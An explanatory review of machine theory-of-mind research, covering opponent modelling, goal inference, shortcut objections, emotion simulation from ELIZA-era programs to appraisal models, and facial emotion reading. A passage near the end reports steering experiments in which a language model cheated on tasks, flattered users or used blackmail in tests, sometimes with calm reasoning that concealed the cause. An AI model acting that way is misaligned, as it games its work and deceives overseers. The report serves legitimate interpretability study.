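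He and colleagues don't say whether the ordinary network received the same statistics. If it didn't, some of the gain may come from the extra information. Also training the opponent network to predict the opponent's actions raised the joined version's reward from 1.04 to 1.34 but lowered the reward of the version with experts from 1.29 to 1.00. With or without this training, the embedding summarises habits, such as buzzing late, and doesn't have to represent what the opponent knows or wants. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) examines when predicting an opponent's actions is useful. It describes a Q-learning agent with a partial view of the game that also predicts where its opponent intends to go.

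### Asking what one would want in the other's place

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to infer goals instead of habits. Their method, Self Other-Modeling, needs no extra network for the other player. The agent's policy is a neural network f with three inputs:

π_self = f(state, own goal, guess at the other's goal)

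To interpret the other player, the agent runs the same network with the roles reversed:

π_other = f(state from the other's position, guess at the other's goal, own goal)

A game then goes as follows:

1. The agent starts by giving every possible goal the same weight in its guess.
2. When the other player moves, the agent runs the reversed network to see how probable that move was under its current guess.
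3. It adjusts the guess to make the move more probable, usually in ten small steps.
4. It puts the goal that now seems likeliest into its own policy and chooses an action.

During step 3, the weights stay fixed and the input changes, which is the opposite of normal training. The weights change only after the game, when the agent learns from its reward.

Suppose a partner steps towards a red coin. If the agent's own policy would often take that step with red coins as the goal but rarely with blue ones, the agent shifts its guess about the partner's goal towards red.

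Raileanu and colleagues drew on simulation theory, but Self Other-Modeling infers the other player's goal from its moves instead of predicting the moves. It resembles inverse planning, except that the planner is the agent's own learned policy, flaws included, rather than a designer's model of rational choice. Because the agent assumes that the other player shares this policy, it doesn't have to infer the planner, which avoids the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

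The researchers compared the method with three rivals. One had no model of the other player, one also learned to predict the other's next action, and one used a separate network adapted from He and colleagues' design. The first game had 12 coins in three colours. Each player had a favourite colour that the other didn't know, and both received the same reward:

(coins of one player's colour)² + (coins of the other's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

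The best strategy is to collect coins of both agents' favourite colours and leave the third. Agents with Self Other-Modeling collected clearly more coins of their partner's colour than of the third, but agents using the three rival methods collected about equal numbers of each. With two of those methods, agents could predict their partner's next action about half the time, so they had learned something about the partner without learning which coins to leave.

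In the second game, two players competed for scarce ingredients to complete different recipes. Self Other-Modeling won about 75–80% of games against the rivals, although an agent that was told its opponent's goal beat it by a large margin. The third game required cooperation because a door stayed open only while someone stood on its switch across the room. One player had to give up its own goal and work out which door the other wanted. The method had its smallest lead in this game. An agent has to learn to head for doors itself before it can use its own policy to interpret a partner doing the same.

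Across the three games, the agents correctly identified the other player's goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, they settled on 80% of these correct guesses within the first five steps. Training took longer because the agent has to revise its guess at every step.

### When the other agent is different

The other players in these experiments were very similar to the agent, having trained in the same games for the same kinds of reward. Raileanu and colleagues left for future work partners with different actions, rewards, roles or strategies, and partners that an agent first meets after training. The method should fail with such partners because it assumes that others would act as the agent does, which is a general weakness of simulation. If a partner likes to take detours, the agent will look for a goal that would have made it take the same route. It also chooses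 from a fixed list of goals, so it can't discover one that isn't on the list.

The reversed formula has a subtler problem. The agent enters its actual goal where the formula calls for the other player's guess at that goal. It therefore simulates a player who already knows what the agent wants, much as a three-year-old assumes that Sally knows where the marble is. This seems to have done limited harm, perhaps because the players guessed each other's goals quickly. Both players also saw the whole board, so neither could have a false belief about where things were.

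*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that store their own beliefs and goals separately from those of others and use both to plan. The paper tests these agents in simulations of foraging and collision avoidance.

In *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation*, Bianco and Ognibene (2022) train an agent to interpret others without simulating them. The agent records its own movements, beliefs and goals as it acts, and a separate network learns from these records, much as Rabinowitz and colleagues had suggested. In one test on a grid, the network had to predict which of four identical-looking objects an actor was seeking, before the actor could see its target. After training on 15 maps, the network was right 58% of the time if it had also learned to predict beliefs and 51% if it hadn't. Across all test cases, the gain was never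 more than 1.9 percentage points, and with only five training maps, learning to predict beliefs made its target predictions slightly worse. The benefit carried over only partly to actors that made decisions differently.

### What can the dominant chimpanzee see?

The opponent network and Self Other-Modeling were both designed with a part for modeling the other agent. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) tested how well an ordinary reinforcement learner could do without one.

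The task came from experiments in which Hare and colleagues put two chimpanzees in facing cages with food between them. A dominant chimpanzee normally takes any food that both can reach. When the dominant chimpanzee couldn't see one of the pieces, the subordinate got more food, apparently because it took into account what its rival could see.

In the simulated version, only the subordinate learned. It received 1,000 points for eating food the dominant couldn't see, lost 1,000 for eating food the dominant could see, and lost 0.1 for every step. Both agents saw only what was in front of them. The subordinate had a short-term memory and trained for 20 million steps.

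Success depended heavily on how the researchers encoded what the agent saw and how it moved. An agent that saw and moved relative to its own position ("food ahead", "go left") took 93.4% of the food it was allowed to eat and avoided 99.3% of the rest. An agent that saw a fixed map and moved by compass directions took 78.5% and avoided 95.9%. An agent that saw from its own position but moved by compass directions took only 32.6% of the permitted food. The avoidance rates mean little alone, since an agent that never moved would score 100%.

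Labash and colleagues trained networks solely to work out what the dominant agent could see. Surprisingly, the map worked better for this. Networks given a map exceeded 90% accuracy after four passes through the data, while those given the agent's own view reached only about 83% after twenty. The agent's own view worked better when the agent also had to walk to the food.

Labash and colleagues then examined the agents' networks with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. In three of the four types of agent, the probes reliably predicted whether the dominant saw the food. The researchers still doubted that the agents had reconstructed their rival's view, because the agents had practised the same task for thousands of episodes, while chimpanzees and small children pass comparable tests without practice. They called the agents' ability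 "level 0" perspective taking.

### The shortcut objection

Three of these researchers developed their doubt into a general objection in *Mind the Gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022), which argues that reward encourages shortcuts, simple rules that score well without the ability the task was supposed to require. Reward depends on what an agent does, not how it decides to do it. No known task requires theory of mind, so nobody can train an agent for it directly.

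The food task shows how simple a shortcut can be. The task has no walls, so a dominant agent facing east sees whatever lies to its east. The subordinate can therefore always tell whether the dominant sees the food by comparing their positions on the grid. No test within the task could distinguish an agent that does this from one that considers its rival's view. A wall between the dominant and the food would make the difference detectable, because comparing positions would then give the wrong answer.

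Aru and colleagues list possible shortcuts for other tasks. In games where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, an agent can copy the other's last move. When three agents have to cover three landmarks, their starting positions may determine who should go where. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game that depends on good hints, an agent can exploit statistical regularities in the play. They also include ToMnet's false-belief test, though ToMnet did not learn from reward. They do not claim that any of these agents used the shortcuts.

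They point out that people use shortcuts too, for instance when another task occupies their attention. A shortcut is good enough if it works in every situation an agent meets, but it may fail when those situations change. Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from humans to build social cognition among robots*, similarly warn that agents trained by reward may only look socially aware, and that this appearance will break down in new situations. The same concern applies to language models. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* cites evidence that small changes to theory-of-mind tasks can sharply reduce the models' scores, and *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning did not give small models a theory of mind that generalises.

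The objection is weaker against Self Other-Modeling, because the agent makes explicit guesses about the other player's goal, which the researchers could compare with the real one. But the designers had built in the process of modelling others. Reward taught the agent to play, and its skill at playing made its simulation of the other player useful.

Aru and colleagues' first remedy is to train agents in open-ended worlds with many cooperative and competitive tasks, where a narrow rule should stop working. They cite XLand as an example but note that nobody knew whether its agents had developed anything like theory of mind. They doubt that varied experience would be enough. Human infants are born with useful biases, such as a tendency to look at faces, and language seems to be essential for understanding false beliefs. Designers might build in similar biases, combine agents with language models,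 or have people rate the agents' behaviour.

They also want researchers to judge agents less by their scores and more by what happens inside them. A researcher would first use a probe to find a component that seems to represent, say, what a rival can see, then remove it. If the agent still succeeds, it probably used a shortcut or didn't need that component. Labash and colleagues had done the probing. Removing the component would be informative but wouldn't settle the matter in the food task, because an agent that compares positions also needs to represent whether the food is visible. A better test would add walls and check whether the same component still gives the right answer. The problem remained in 2026, when *Smart Alone, Blind Together* argued that accuracy does not prove theory of mind in teams of agents.

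### Rewarding agents for predicting beliefs

Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the usual order. They did not set a task and hope that theory of mind would emerge. They paid agents for predicting what others believe:

reward = task reward − λ × average error in predicting the agents' beliefs

The number λ sets how much prediction error lowers the reward. Agents therefore also have a reason to seek situations where they can learn what others believe, for example by watching them.

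Each agent's network has a layer whose outputs represent particular beliefs, such as which of two landmarks is the target. This layer learns from the correct answers. A second set of numbers carries the other information the agent needs, and a penalty keeps information about the beliefs out of it so that the agent can't bypass the belief layer. To predict another agent's beliefs, the network starts with its own agent's beliefs and adds a learned correction. Jara-Ettinger had suggested much the same starting point.

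Oguntola and colleagues tested the method in a game of deception. Two green agents try to stay near a target landmark without revealing to a red agent which of two landmarks it is. The green agents get information about their distance from the target, while the red agent has to judge which landmark it is from their movements. With belief layers but no reward for predicting others' beliefs, the green agents' average score was 2.21 and the red agent's was −15.17. When the green agents received the extra reward, their average rose to 2.76 and the red agent's fell to −17.78. When the red agent received it instead, its average rose to −14.01 and the green agents' fell to 1.64. The green agents sometimes swapped landmarks when they had the extra reward, and the red agent moved more decisively when it had the reward.

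These are preliminary results from one simple game, averaged over five training runs with the best settings. When everybody's beliefs are true, an agent can predict the others' beliefs by copying its own, so only false or incomplete beliefs test whether it has learned anything about the others. The scores show that the extra reward helped, but they don't measure how well the agents predicted such beliefs. Training requires access to the other agents' belief layers, which makes the method hard to apply to people, although the trained agents can work without this access.

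### ToMnet inside a team

*ToMCAT* returns to predicting behaviour, but puts the predictor inside an agent that has to act. It uses a version of Overcooked in which two agents make and serve soup, with a counter in the middle that makes it hard for either to work alone. Each agent's ToMnet passes its two embeddings to a diffusion model, a network that gradually refines random numbers, in this case into a plan for the whole team. The agent follows the plan until what it sees differs too much from what the plan predicted, then makes a new one. This worked about as well as replanning at every step and required only about a third as many plans.

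Both modules learned from recordings of other agents, not from reward. The developers first used reinforcement learning to train 21 pairs of agents with different roles, such as a cook, a server and a follower that mostly stays close to its teammate, then recorded 1,000 episodes from each pair. In the main tests, they paired a ToMCAT agent with one of the reward-trained agents. The table shows the average team reward, where each soup is worth 20.

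| What guides the agent's plans | Known teammate | Unknown teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its observations | 10.88 | 10.64 |
| Its own role | 14.24 | 14.24 |
| Its own role and both ToMnet embeddings | 23.52 | 12.52 |
| Comparison: two reward-trained agents | 41.96 | 10.36 |

"Known" means the agent had recordings of four earlier episodes with that type of teammate. With these recordings, the embeddings raised the team's output from about 0.7 soups per episode to 1.2. Two reward-trained agents that had practised together did much better, at 2.1 soups, but this approach would require separate practice for every pairing.

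The advantage disappeared with unknown teammates. The agent with embeddings did no better than one that knew only its own role, and the margins of error of all four scores overlap. The abstract nevertheless calls theory-of-mind inferences especially important when the agent has no prior information about its teammates.

ToMnet did learn about these strangers during an episode, with the average probability it gave to the teammate's true role rising as high as 0.89. The developers suggest that the planner could not use this knowledge well because it always had four earlier episodes to draw on during training, and because the recordings came only from pairs that had learned to work together. They propose training with fewer or no past episodes and adding recordings of agents paired at random.

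## Why did some designers want emotion included?

The agents in the experiments so far had goals, habits and sometimes false beliefs, but nothing like a mood. A teammate in Overcooked, for example, may be a cook or a server, but it is never tired, offended or afraid. Some designers thought these agents lacked much of what makes people hard to predict. They wanted machines to deal with both hot cognition, which is thinking affected by emotion, and cold cognition, which is thinking without emotional involvement.

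Early programs that imitated human thought mostly solved problems, formed concepts or recognised patterns. In a 1963 paper on simulating hot cognition by computer, the psychologist Robert Abelson complained that such work left out thinking about "affect-laden objects", the things people love or hate (quoted in Wilson 1999, *Critical/cognition*).

### The ideology machine

Abelson and his students had been working on such a program since the late 1950s. Abelson and Carroll published a version in 1965, the "ideology machine", which Wardrip-Fruin (2008) explains in *EP 4.3*. It imitated the beliefs of Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for US president in 1964. Each belief joined a concept, such as "Cuba", to a predicate, such as "subverts Latin America". Each concept and predicate also had a number for how good or bad the believer thought it was.

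A user typed in a claim and the name of the person making it. If a trusted source reported that a good actor had done something good, the program expressed joy and stored the claim. If the source reported that a bad actor had done something bad, the program expressed regret and stored the claim. Other combinations could make the program resist the claim in one of two ways.

One was denial, in which the program searched its memory for support for the opposite claim and was instructed to find it credible if at all possible. To accept a general statement about liberals, for instance, it needed examples covering at least half the liberals in its memory.

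The other was rationalisation, in which the program accepted the claim but excused the actor. It could find someone else who controlled the actor ("Red China controls Cambodia"), treat the result as an accident, or find a later benefit. Abelson and Carroll illustrated the last with a joke that their simulation's silly results would enrich their understanding. The program also recorded which excuses had worked and tried similar ones later, so it could develop a paranoid or an apologetic style.

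The numbers for good and bad therefore labeled the beliefs and also determined which conclusion the program looked for. A reasoner without emotion would have searched equally hard for evidence on both sides.

The ideology machine modelled one believer and did not infer what anyone else believed. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, saw that an observer could use the same structure. In 1966 he proposed that ELIZA should gradually build a model of its user's beliefs and use it to detect contradictions and rationalisations. This would have been an early machine theory of mind, but according to Wardrip-Fruin nobody built it.

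### PARRY's fear, anger and mistrust

The feelings in Abelson's program were fixed attitudes. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wanted emotions that rose and fell during a conversation. *Artificial Paranoia* (Colby, Weber and Hilf, 1971) describes his program PARRY, which simulated a 28-year-old post office clerk who had quarrelled with a bookmaker and thought gangsters might take revenge. Psychiatrists interviewed the program by teletype.

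PARRY first searched each message for signs of bad intentions. In examples from *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid* (Colby and Hilf, 1972), the program classified "You are mentally ill" as humiliation, "You belong in a hospital" as an attempt to control it, and a mention of electric shocks as a physical threat. It classified "I would like to help you" as a sign of good intentions, and messages with no signs of either as neutral.

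Humiliation and control raised a number called anger, and threats raised one called fear. Both ran from 0 to 20 and followed the rule

new level = old level + r × (20 − old level)

where r depended on the provocation. If r is 0.3, fear rises from 10 to 13, but only from 18 to 18.6. Any increase in fear or anger also increased mistrust. After each exchange, anger fell by 1, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by only 0.05. It would take three calm exchanges to work off three points of anger, ten for fear and sixty for mistrust. The lowest level to which mistrust could return also went up with every provocation, so an upsetting interview always left PARRY more suspicious than before.

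These numbers affected both what PARRY said and how it interpreted the interviewer. When fear was high, it asked evasive questions about the interviewer's motives or ended the interview, and when anger was high, it insulted the interviewer. It took an ambiguous word as a reference to its delusions only if mistrust was above a threshold. A compliment normally calmed it, but made it angrier when mistrust was high, as if the interviewer were trying to pacify it. In one sample interview, the interviewer asked whether PARRY was sure about the Mafia's plans, and its fear, anger and mistrust all rose. When the interviewer then claimed to be doing their best, PARRY stopped answering.

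PARRY attributed intentions to another person, and its own emotional state distorted those attributions, so in a limited sense it had a theory of mind. It recognized only three kinds of intention, which it identified by matching words. Colby (1974) reports in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* that a later version also modeled the interviewer, inferring how competent and helpful the person was.

To test the 1971 program, Colby and Hilf had eight psychiatrists each interview PARRY and a real patient, then sent pairs of transcripts to other experts and asked which was the computer. Of 41 psychiatrists who replied, 21 were right, as were 32 of 67 computer scientists, which is about what random guessing would produce. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if judges who knew both fields could question it themselves. Weizenbaum mocked this kind of evidence by publishing a program that never responded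 to any input and presenting it as a perfect simulation of an autistic child.

A critic could also say that the stock replies sounded so paranoid that the emotions were unnecessary. Colby answered by testing a version of the program that picked its replies at random. Psychiatrists rated this version's "thought disorder" at 5.94 on a scale from 0 to 9, against 3.78 for the normal PARRY and 2.99 for patients. So the rules for choosing a reply mattered, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference was due to fear, anger and mistrust, because random selection disabled all the rules at once.

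### Cause, evidence and empathy

Emotion can enter a machine's model of other people in several ways, which are often confused in proposals for "emotional AI". Baker and colleagues explained inverse planning with the example of a student looking for lunch, and the same example can show how these ways differ.

Emotion may be a hidden cause of what a person does. Someone who is anxious about an exam may eat at the nearest food truck even if he prefers another. An observer that ignores his anxiety will draw the wrong conclusion about his taste in food.

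Emotion may also be evidence of what someone wants. Suppose the student in the worked example walks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and frowns. Before the frown, the observer thought he was equally likely to prefer Mexican or Lebanese food, at 47% each. If a frown is twelve times as likely from someone who wanted Mexican food as from someone who wanted Lebanese, the odds become twelve to one in favour of Mexican, before he has taken a step back towards the Korean truck. If a frown is only twice as likely, because the student also frowns at the sun, the odds are two to one.

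Finally, the observer may have an emotion of its own, or something that works like one. In simulation theory, an observer could put itself in the student's place, work out that the wrong truck would disappoint it, and attribute the same disappointment to him. This would be a form of empathy if it also changed how the observer treats him. PARRY is a warning that an observer's own emotions may make it worse at understanding others.

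*Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) reviews models of how people reason about emotions. Some models predict the reaction an event will cause, and others infer an unseen cause or another mental state from a reaction. An observer that can predict reactions can in principle use Bayes' rule to reason backward from them, so prediction is a good place to start.

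### Calculating emotions from goals

Many theories hold that emotions come from appraisal, the evaluation of an event against one's goals and expectations. For instance, an unexpected event may frighten someone if it harms their goals and they can't cope with it. This makes emotion convenient for an engineer, because an agent that already has goals and expectations has most of what it needs for appraisal.

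Si and colleagues built appraisal into Thespian, a system for interactive stories that uses PsychSim's agents. Each agent already predicts changes in its own and others' utility, and the program calculates five appraisals from these predictions. Most of their examples come from *Little Red Riding Hood*.

| Appraisal | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Size of the change in utility, divided by the utility before | A meal adds 10 to the wolf's utility. Its relevance is 10 if the wolf was at 1 (very hungry) and 1 if it was at 10 |
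| Congruence | The same, but negative if utility fell | The meal suits the wolf's goals and so counts as positive |
| Accountability | Who acted, and whether someone else had left them no better choice | A commander, not the marksmen who had to obey |
| Control | Probability that something will end a bad situation | Granny, inside the wolf, thinks the hunter is nearby with probability 50% and that his shot would kill the wolf with probability 60%, which gives 30% |
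| Novelty | How poorly the action fits what the observer thinks the actor wants | The wolf does something other than what would serve it best |

Accountability shows best why appraisal needs a theory of mind. In the firing-squad example, the marksmen first refuse to shoot a prisoner, then do so when the commander insists. The program first works out what would have happened to the marksmen if they had acted differently. They did not want to kill the prisoner and would have been worse off under every alternative, so the program classifies them as coerced. It then simulates the commander acting differently, finds that the marksmen would have been free to refuse, and assigns the commander full responsibility. Another researcher's model of blame, which had passed a test against people's judgments, gives the same result.

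Because each agent has a model of the others, it can run the same calculations from their point of view. If Granny thinks the hunter never misses, she has more hope than the hunter would expect from his own 60% success rate. Agents can therefore be wrong about each other's feelings, just as Sally can be wrong about where her marble is.

The formulas are less reliable than the stories suggest. In one demonstration, two people make small talk, and the opening greeting gets a relevance score of about 30 billion, while the next remarks score below 1. The formula divides by the earlier utility, which presumably started near zero. The novelty example also seems to contain an error. Si and colleagues give 0.37 for the second-best of the wolf's five options, but their formula gives 0.77. It gives 0.36 for the best option, so even the most predictable action counts as fairly novel.

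A larger limitation is that the emotions don't affect what the agents do, whereas PARRY's emotions, though crude, changed what it said next. Si and colleagues say that their agents still act on "cold" reasoning and that emotion is a response to what has happened. They left its effects on decisions and beliefs for future work. An observer using this system could predict that Granny is afraid, but not that fear will make her overlook the door.

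Psychologists also disagree about whether appraisal precedes emotion. As Wilson recounts, Zajonc argued in 1980 that a person's first reaction may be emotional and come before any thorough processing of information. Lazarus replied that appraisal underlies every emotion but need not be conscious or rational. If Zajonc was right, a system that derives all emotions from goals will miss some, such as the alarm of a pedestrian who jumps at a car horn before knowing what it was.

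### Predicting envy and guilt in a game show

Si and colleagues demonstrated their system on a few invented scenes. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, tested a related idea against the judgments of more than 2,000 people.

One study used the final round of the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two players, say Arthur and Bella, promise each other in front of an audience to share a pot of money, then secretly choose to split or steal. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. People who see only the choices and the size of the pot can predict fairly specific emotions. When Bella steals, observers expect Arthur to feel more envy and contempt if he chose to split, and more guilt if he also tried to steal.

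The model makes such predictions in three stages. It begins with inverse planning, which infers what Arthur wants and expects from his choice. Leaving out some details, the value of an outcome to him is

U = w₁ × (his winnings) − w₂ × (how far he is ahead of Bella) − w₃ × (how far he is behind her)

The model averages over what Bella might do and applies the softmax rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pot is 100, Arthur thinks there is an 80% chance that Bella will split, and his weights are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Splitting is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6, and stealing is worth 0.8 × (40 − 60) = −16, so he will split. If he hardly minded getting ahead (w₂ = 0.1), stealing would be worth 0.8 × (40 − 10) = 24, and he would steal. An observer who sees Arthur split can work backwards and infer that he probably dislikes taking more than his share and probably trusts Bella.

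The full model adds reputation, because Arthur is on television and cares what the audience will conclude about his weights. The model of Arthur therefore contains a smaller model of the audience using inverse planning to infer those weights.

The second stage computes appraisals by comparing what Arthur got with what he expected, with what he would have got by choosing differently, and with what he would have got if Bella had chosen differently. In the example, Arthur gets −50 if Bella steals, but he expected 6 and would have got 20 if she had split. The model makes these comparisons separately for money, fairness and reputation.

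In the last stage, the model turns 19 appraisals into 20 emotions. Houlihan and colleagues had 554 people predict players' feelings and fitted the connections between appraisals and emotions to the answers, rather than defining the emotions by hand. Envy, for example, depended on being further behind the other player than expected and on whether a different choice by that player would have prevented this.

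They then tested the model against predictions from 1,512 other people about 20 players, each with a photograph and a short description. They measured agreement with a concordance coefficient, which is 1 when the model's numbers equal people's. The full model scored 0.854. A version that could not infer anything from the player's choice scored 0.762, and one that used only money scored 0.663. The money-only version mostly failed to predict envy, guilt, gratitude or respect. It also did badly on joy, since people expected someone who shared a pot to be about as happy as someone who stole all of it.

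The comparison supports the claim that people consider social motives when they predict emotions, but it probably overstates how much those motives matter. The money-only version used two appraisals instead of 19, and it left out comparisons with other possible monetary outcomes as well as everything about fairness and reputation.

The players' descriptions also affected people's predictions. People thought a software engineer who had split would mind being cheated more than a city councillor would, and they expected the engineer to feel more envy when it happened. The model reproduced some of these differences using other people's ratings of what each player cared about. A photograph and a job title are weak evidence for such a judgment, so a machine that matches people here has learned their stereotypes.

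Houlihan and colleagues say they modelled people's intuitive theory of emotion, not emotion itself. Nobody checked how any contestant felt. They cite other work that did use people's own reports, in which a simple classifier used ratings of 25 appraisals for 6,000 real events to pick the emotion the person had reported from a list of 14. It was right in 51% of cases, which is far better than chance.

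The model also doesn't predict what Arthur will do to Bella after he has his emotion. Houlihan and colleagues point to a separate model by Yang Wu and colleagues that uses emotion as evidence. It infers from a smile that someone wanted an outcome and from wide eyes that they had not expected it.

### The argument of 2020

Cuzzolin and colleagues argued in 2020 that AI had become very good at "cold" cognition but had hardly begun on "hot" cognition, which involves emotion and includes theory of mind. They thought machines would need theory of mind to drive safely among people, provide empathetic healthcare and earn trust.

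Their evidence for the first step is that computers beat people at chess and Go and can diagnose disease from images of the retina. But they also mention fatal accidents with self-driving prototypes, which they attribute to failures in detecting objects and tracking obstacles. The accidents are good evidence that the cars were not ready, but not that a grasp of emotion would have helped, since those tasks don't involve emotion. Researchers had also not ignored emotion entirely. According to Wilson, writing in 1999, the computer simulation of emotion that Abelson's circle began in the 1960s did not survive in later AI, but the idea resurfaced in the affective computing of Rosalind Picard, who worked on devices to recognise and express emotions. A fairer complaint, which Wilson also accepts, is that mainstream AI gave emotion little attention.

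The claim that theory of mind belongs to hot cognition depends on what "hot" means. Cuzzolin and colleagues first describe hot cognition as the way emotional states influence thinking, then extend the term to all social cognition. Under the wider meaning, theory of mind is hot by definition, but an engineer learns nothing about emotion from that. A child can pass the Sally-Anne test without considering how Sally feels. The paper's examples hardly need emotion either. Children run across the road because they want ice cream, and an elderly person takes the lift because stairs are hard work.

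Two years later, three of the four researchers, now working with Langley, took a more moderate position and described theory of mind as a mixture of hot and cold processes. They compare theory-theory, which infers mental states by reasoning, to cold cognition, and simulation, which draws on one's own motivations, to hot cognition. They add that neither is purely hot or cold. They also report that people who are good at theory of mind tend to be good at recognising emotions. This fits the idea that the two abilities belong together, but it doesn't show that either requires the other.

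For cars, the case for representing desires and knowledge is much stronger than the case for representing emotions, although anger or panic surely affects how some people drive. In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney (2026) doubts the broader claim that machines working with people always need theory of mind, because it uses computation and can be unnecessary or harmful. Gurney's main example is a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, that built AI coaches for search-and-rescue teams. The teams could do well without much social interaction, so the coaches had little use for theory of mind, though the coaches still helped. Gurney proposes that a machine should decide when to reason about minds, for instance when the other party knows things the machine doesn't and no simpler analysis will do.

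The case for including emotion is strongest in healthcare, where a patient's distress may itself need treatment. However, Cuzzolin and colleagues offer little evidence for it. They describe robots that improved the maths and social skills of children with autism by personalising games and estimating how engaged the children were. The robots' developers were still planning to add emotions such as confusion and excitement, so the reported benefits came without them.

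The paper argues that people will trust AI more when they realise that it can reason as they do, but it offers no evidence for this. PARRY, which simulated paranoid thinking, reasoned a little like some people do, but that would not be a good reason to rely on it. Knowing what someone feels helps a swindler as much as a nurse, so the effect on trust ought to depend on what the machine does with the knowledge.

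The paper stresses hot cognition, but its proposed design includes little about emotion. Small neural networks would represent relations between mental states, and the only emotional example is that an angry person is likely to hurt someone. Cuzzolin and colleagues also link the simulation of other minds to empathy, and suggest that experts should label people's emotional states in the data. They treat emotion as one more mental state in a chain, and don't say where anger comes from, how long it lasts, whom it is directed at or how it alters a person's reasoning. PARRY already modeled most of these things in 1971, and Si and colleagues' agents could at least work out whom to blame.

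A design that followed the definition would let emotion change how a person plans. Anger might make someone consider fewer options, look less far ahead or act more randomly (a lower β in the softmax rule). But this worsens the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. If an angry driver cuts in front of a bus, the observer can attribute the manoeuvre to a wish to hurt somebody or to poor judgment caused by anger, because it looks the same either way. The observer needs some independent sign of the emotion, and designers have usually looked for one in the person's face.

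### Can a machine read a face?

Facial expressions are weaker evidence of emotion than they seem. A 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But how people express an emotion varies widely between cultures, situations and individuals, and the same expression can go with several emotions. Someone who scowls may be angry, concentrating or reacting to a bad joke.

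As with the frowning student, the strength of an expression as evidence depends on how much likelier it is under one explanation than under another, and for many expressions the ratio is small. A machine can compensate by combining the face with the situation. A scowl from a man whose partner has just stolen the pot is a good sign of anger, although most of the information then comes from the theft. Software that labels a face without information about what has happened can't do this. Its accuracy on posed photographs is a poor guide to its accuracy in a hospital, and labels from experts who look at the same faces would have the same weakness.

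People may also object to a machine that reads their feelings correctly. If an employer installs a camera that scores enthusiasm, employees can hardly refuse it and may have to act cheerful all day. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices.

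The law allows much of what Cuzzolin and colleagues envisioned, because patients and pedestrians are not usually at work or at school, and a system that monitors a bus driver for distress may qualify as a safety measure. A classroom robot that infers excitement or confusion from children's faces would be harder to justify unless it had a medical purpose. A model like Houlihan and colleagues', which predicts emotions from events and choices, uses no biometric data.

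### Emotions inside language models

Recent language models contain representations of emotions that none of these designers put there. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes such representations in the company's model Claude. Each is a pattern in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as "desperate" or "calm". Anthropic suggests that they arise because training pushes a model to act like a character with human traits, and such a model may naturally develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

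The researchers then changed the patterns to see whether they affected behaviour, a method called steering. The technology news site The Decoder reports that strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat more often on tasks, getting a good score without doing the work. Strengthening "calm" made it cheat less. The emotion patterns also influenced the model's preferences and how often it flattered users or used blackmail in tests. Anthropic calls them functional emotions and says they may work quite differently from human ones and don't imply that the model feels anything. A separate study by Wang and colleagues, which the LessWrong post *When emotion descriptors fail* summarises, traced the components that produce emotional expression in a language model's text.

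This comes closer to Abelson's hot cognition than Si and colleagues' agents did, because the state changes what the system does. Labash and colleagues had probed a network for information about what a rival could see. Steering goes further by showing that the patterns affect the outcome. It doesn't show whether the model uses the same patterns to work out how somebody else feels, or whether its answer would be right.

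The experiments also show that an observer modelling an AI system cannot always infer its internal state from its text. When the researchers weakened the "calm" pattern, the change was visible because the model wrote outbursts in capital letters and openly speculated about whether it was supposed to cheat. When they strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model sometimes cheated while its reasoning remained methodical and composed. In those cases the state caused the behaviour but left no evidence in the text, so an observer would have had to look inside the network to detect it.

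## How were neural networks and reinforcement learning to connect mental states?

Cuzzolin and colleagues described their own design in a single paragraph of the 2020 paper. Small neural networks, called blocks, would each represent a relation between mental states. A machine would connect several blocks to simulate a certain kind of person in a certain setting, and would learn from experience which connections work best. In May 2026, Cuzzolin and Morelli published a much longer version, in which they call the blocks modules and a way of connecting them a layout. The machine assembles a layout for each stereotype, which is a class of people such as children or construction workers.

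The main argument for modules is that different simulations can reuse them. Cuzzolin and Morelli estimate that a person deals with several thousand individuals in a lifetime, in perhaps hundreds of overlapping classes, and they think learning a separate network for each would be impractical. Simulations of children and construction workers could share many modules and differ only in how they connect them. But other designs also avoid separate networks. ToMnet, for instance, uses a single network for all agents, with a short character embedding for each. Modules therefore need some further advantage to justify them, such as coping better with new combinations of motives or producing a simulation that people can read.

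### From personality to footsteps

The modules link mental states that last for different lengths of time. A hungry person may want to make a sandwich, which leads to narrower intentions, such as looking for bread in the pantry, cutting the bread and opening the fridge. These lead to standing up and walking to the kitchen. Cuzzolin and Morelli put long-lasting states at the top of a hierarchy and brief ones at the bottom. They see no sharp boundary between desires and intentions, because an intention is a desire broken down into smaller and more immediate parts. A layout may therefore contain several copies of a module at different levels, and may also contain loops.

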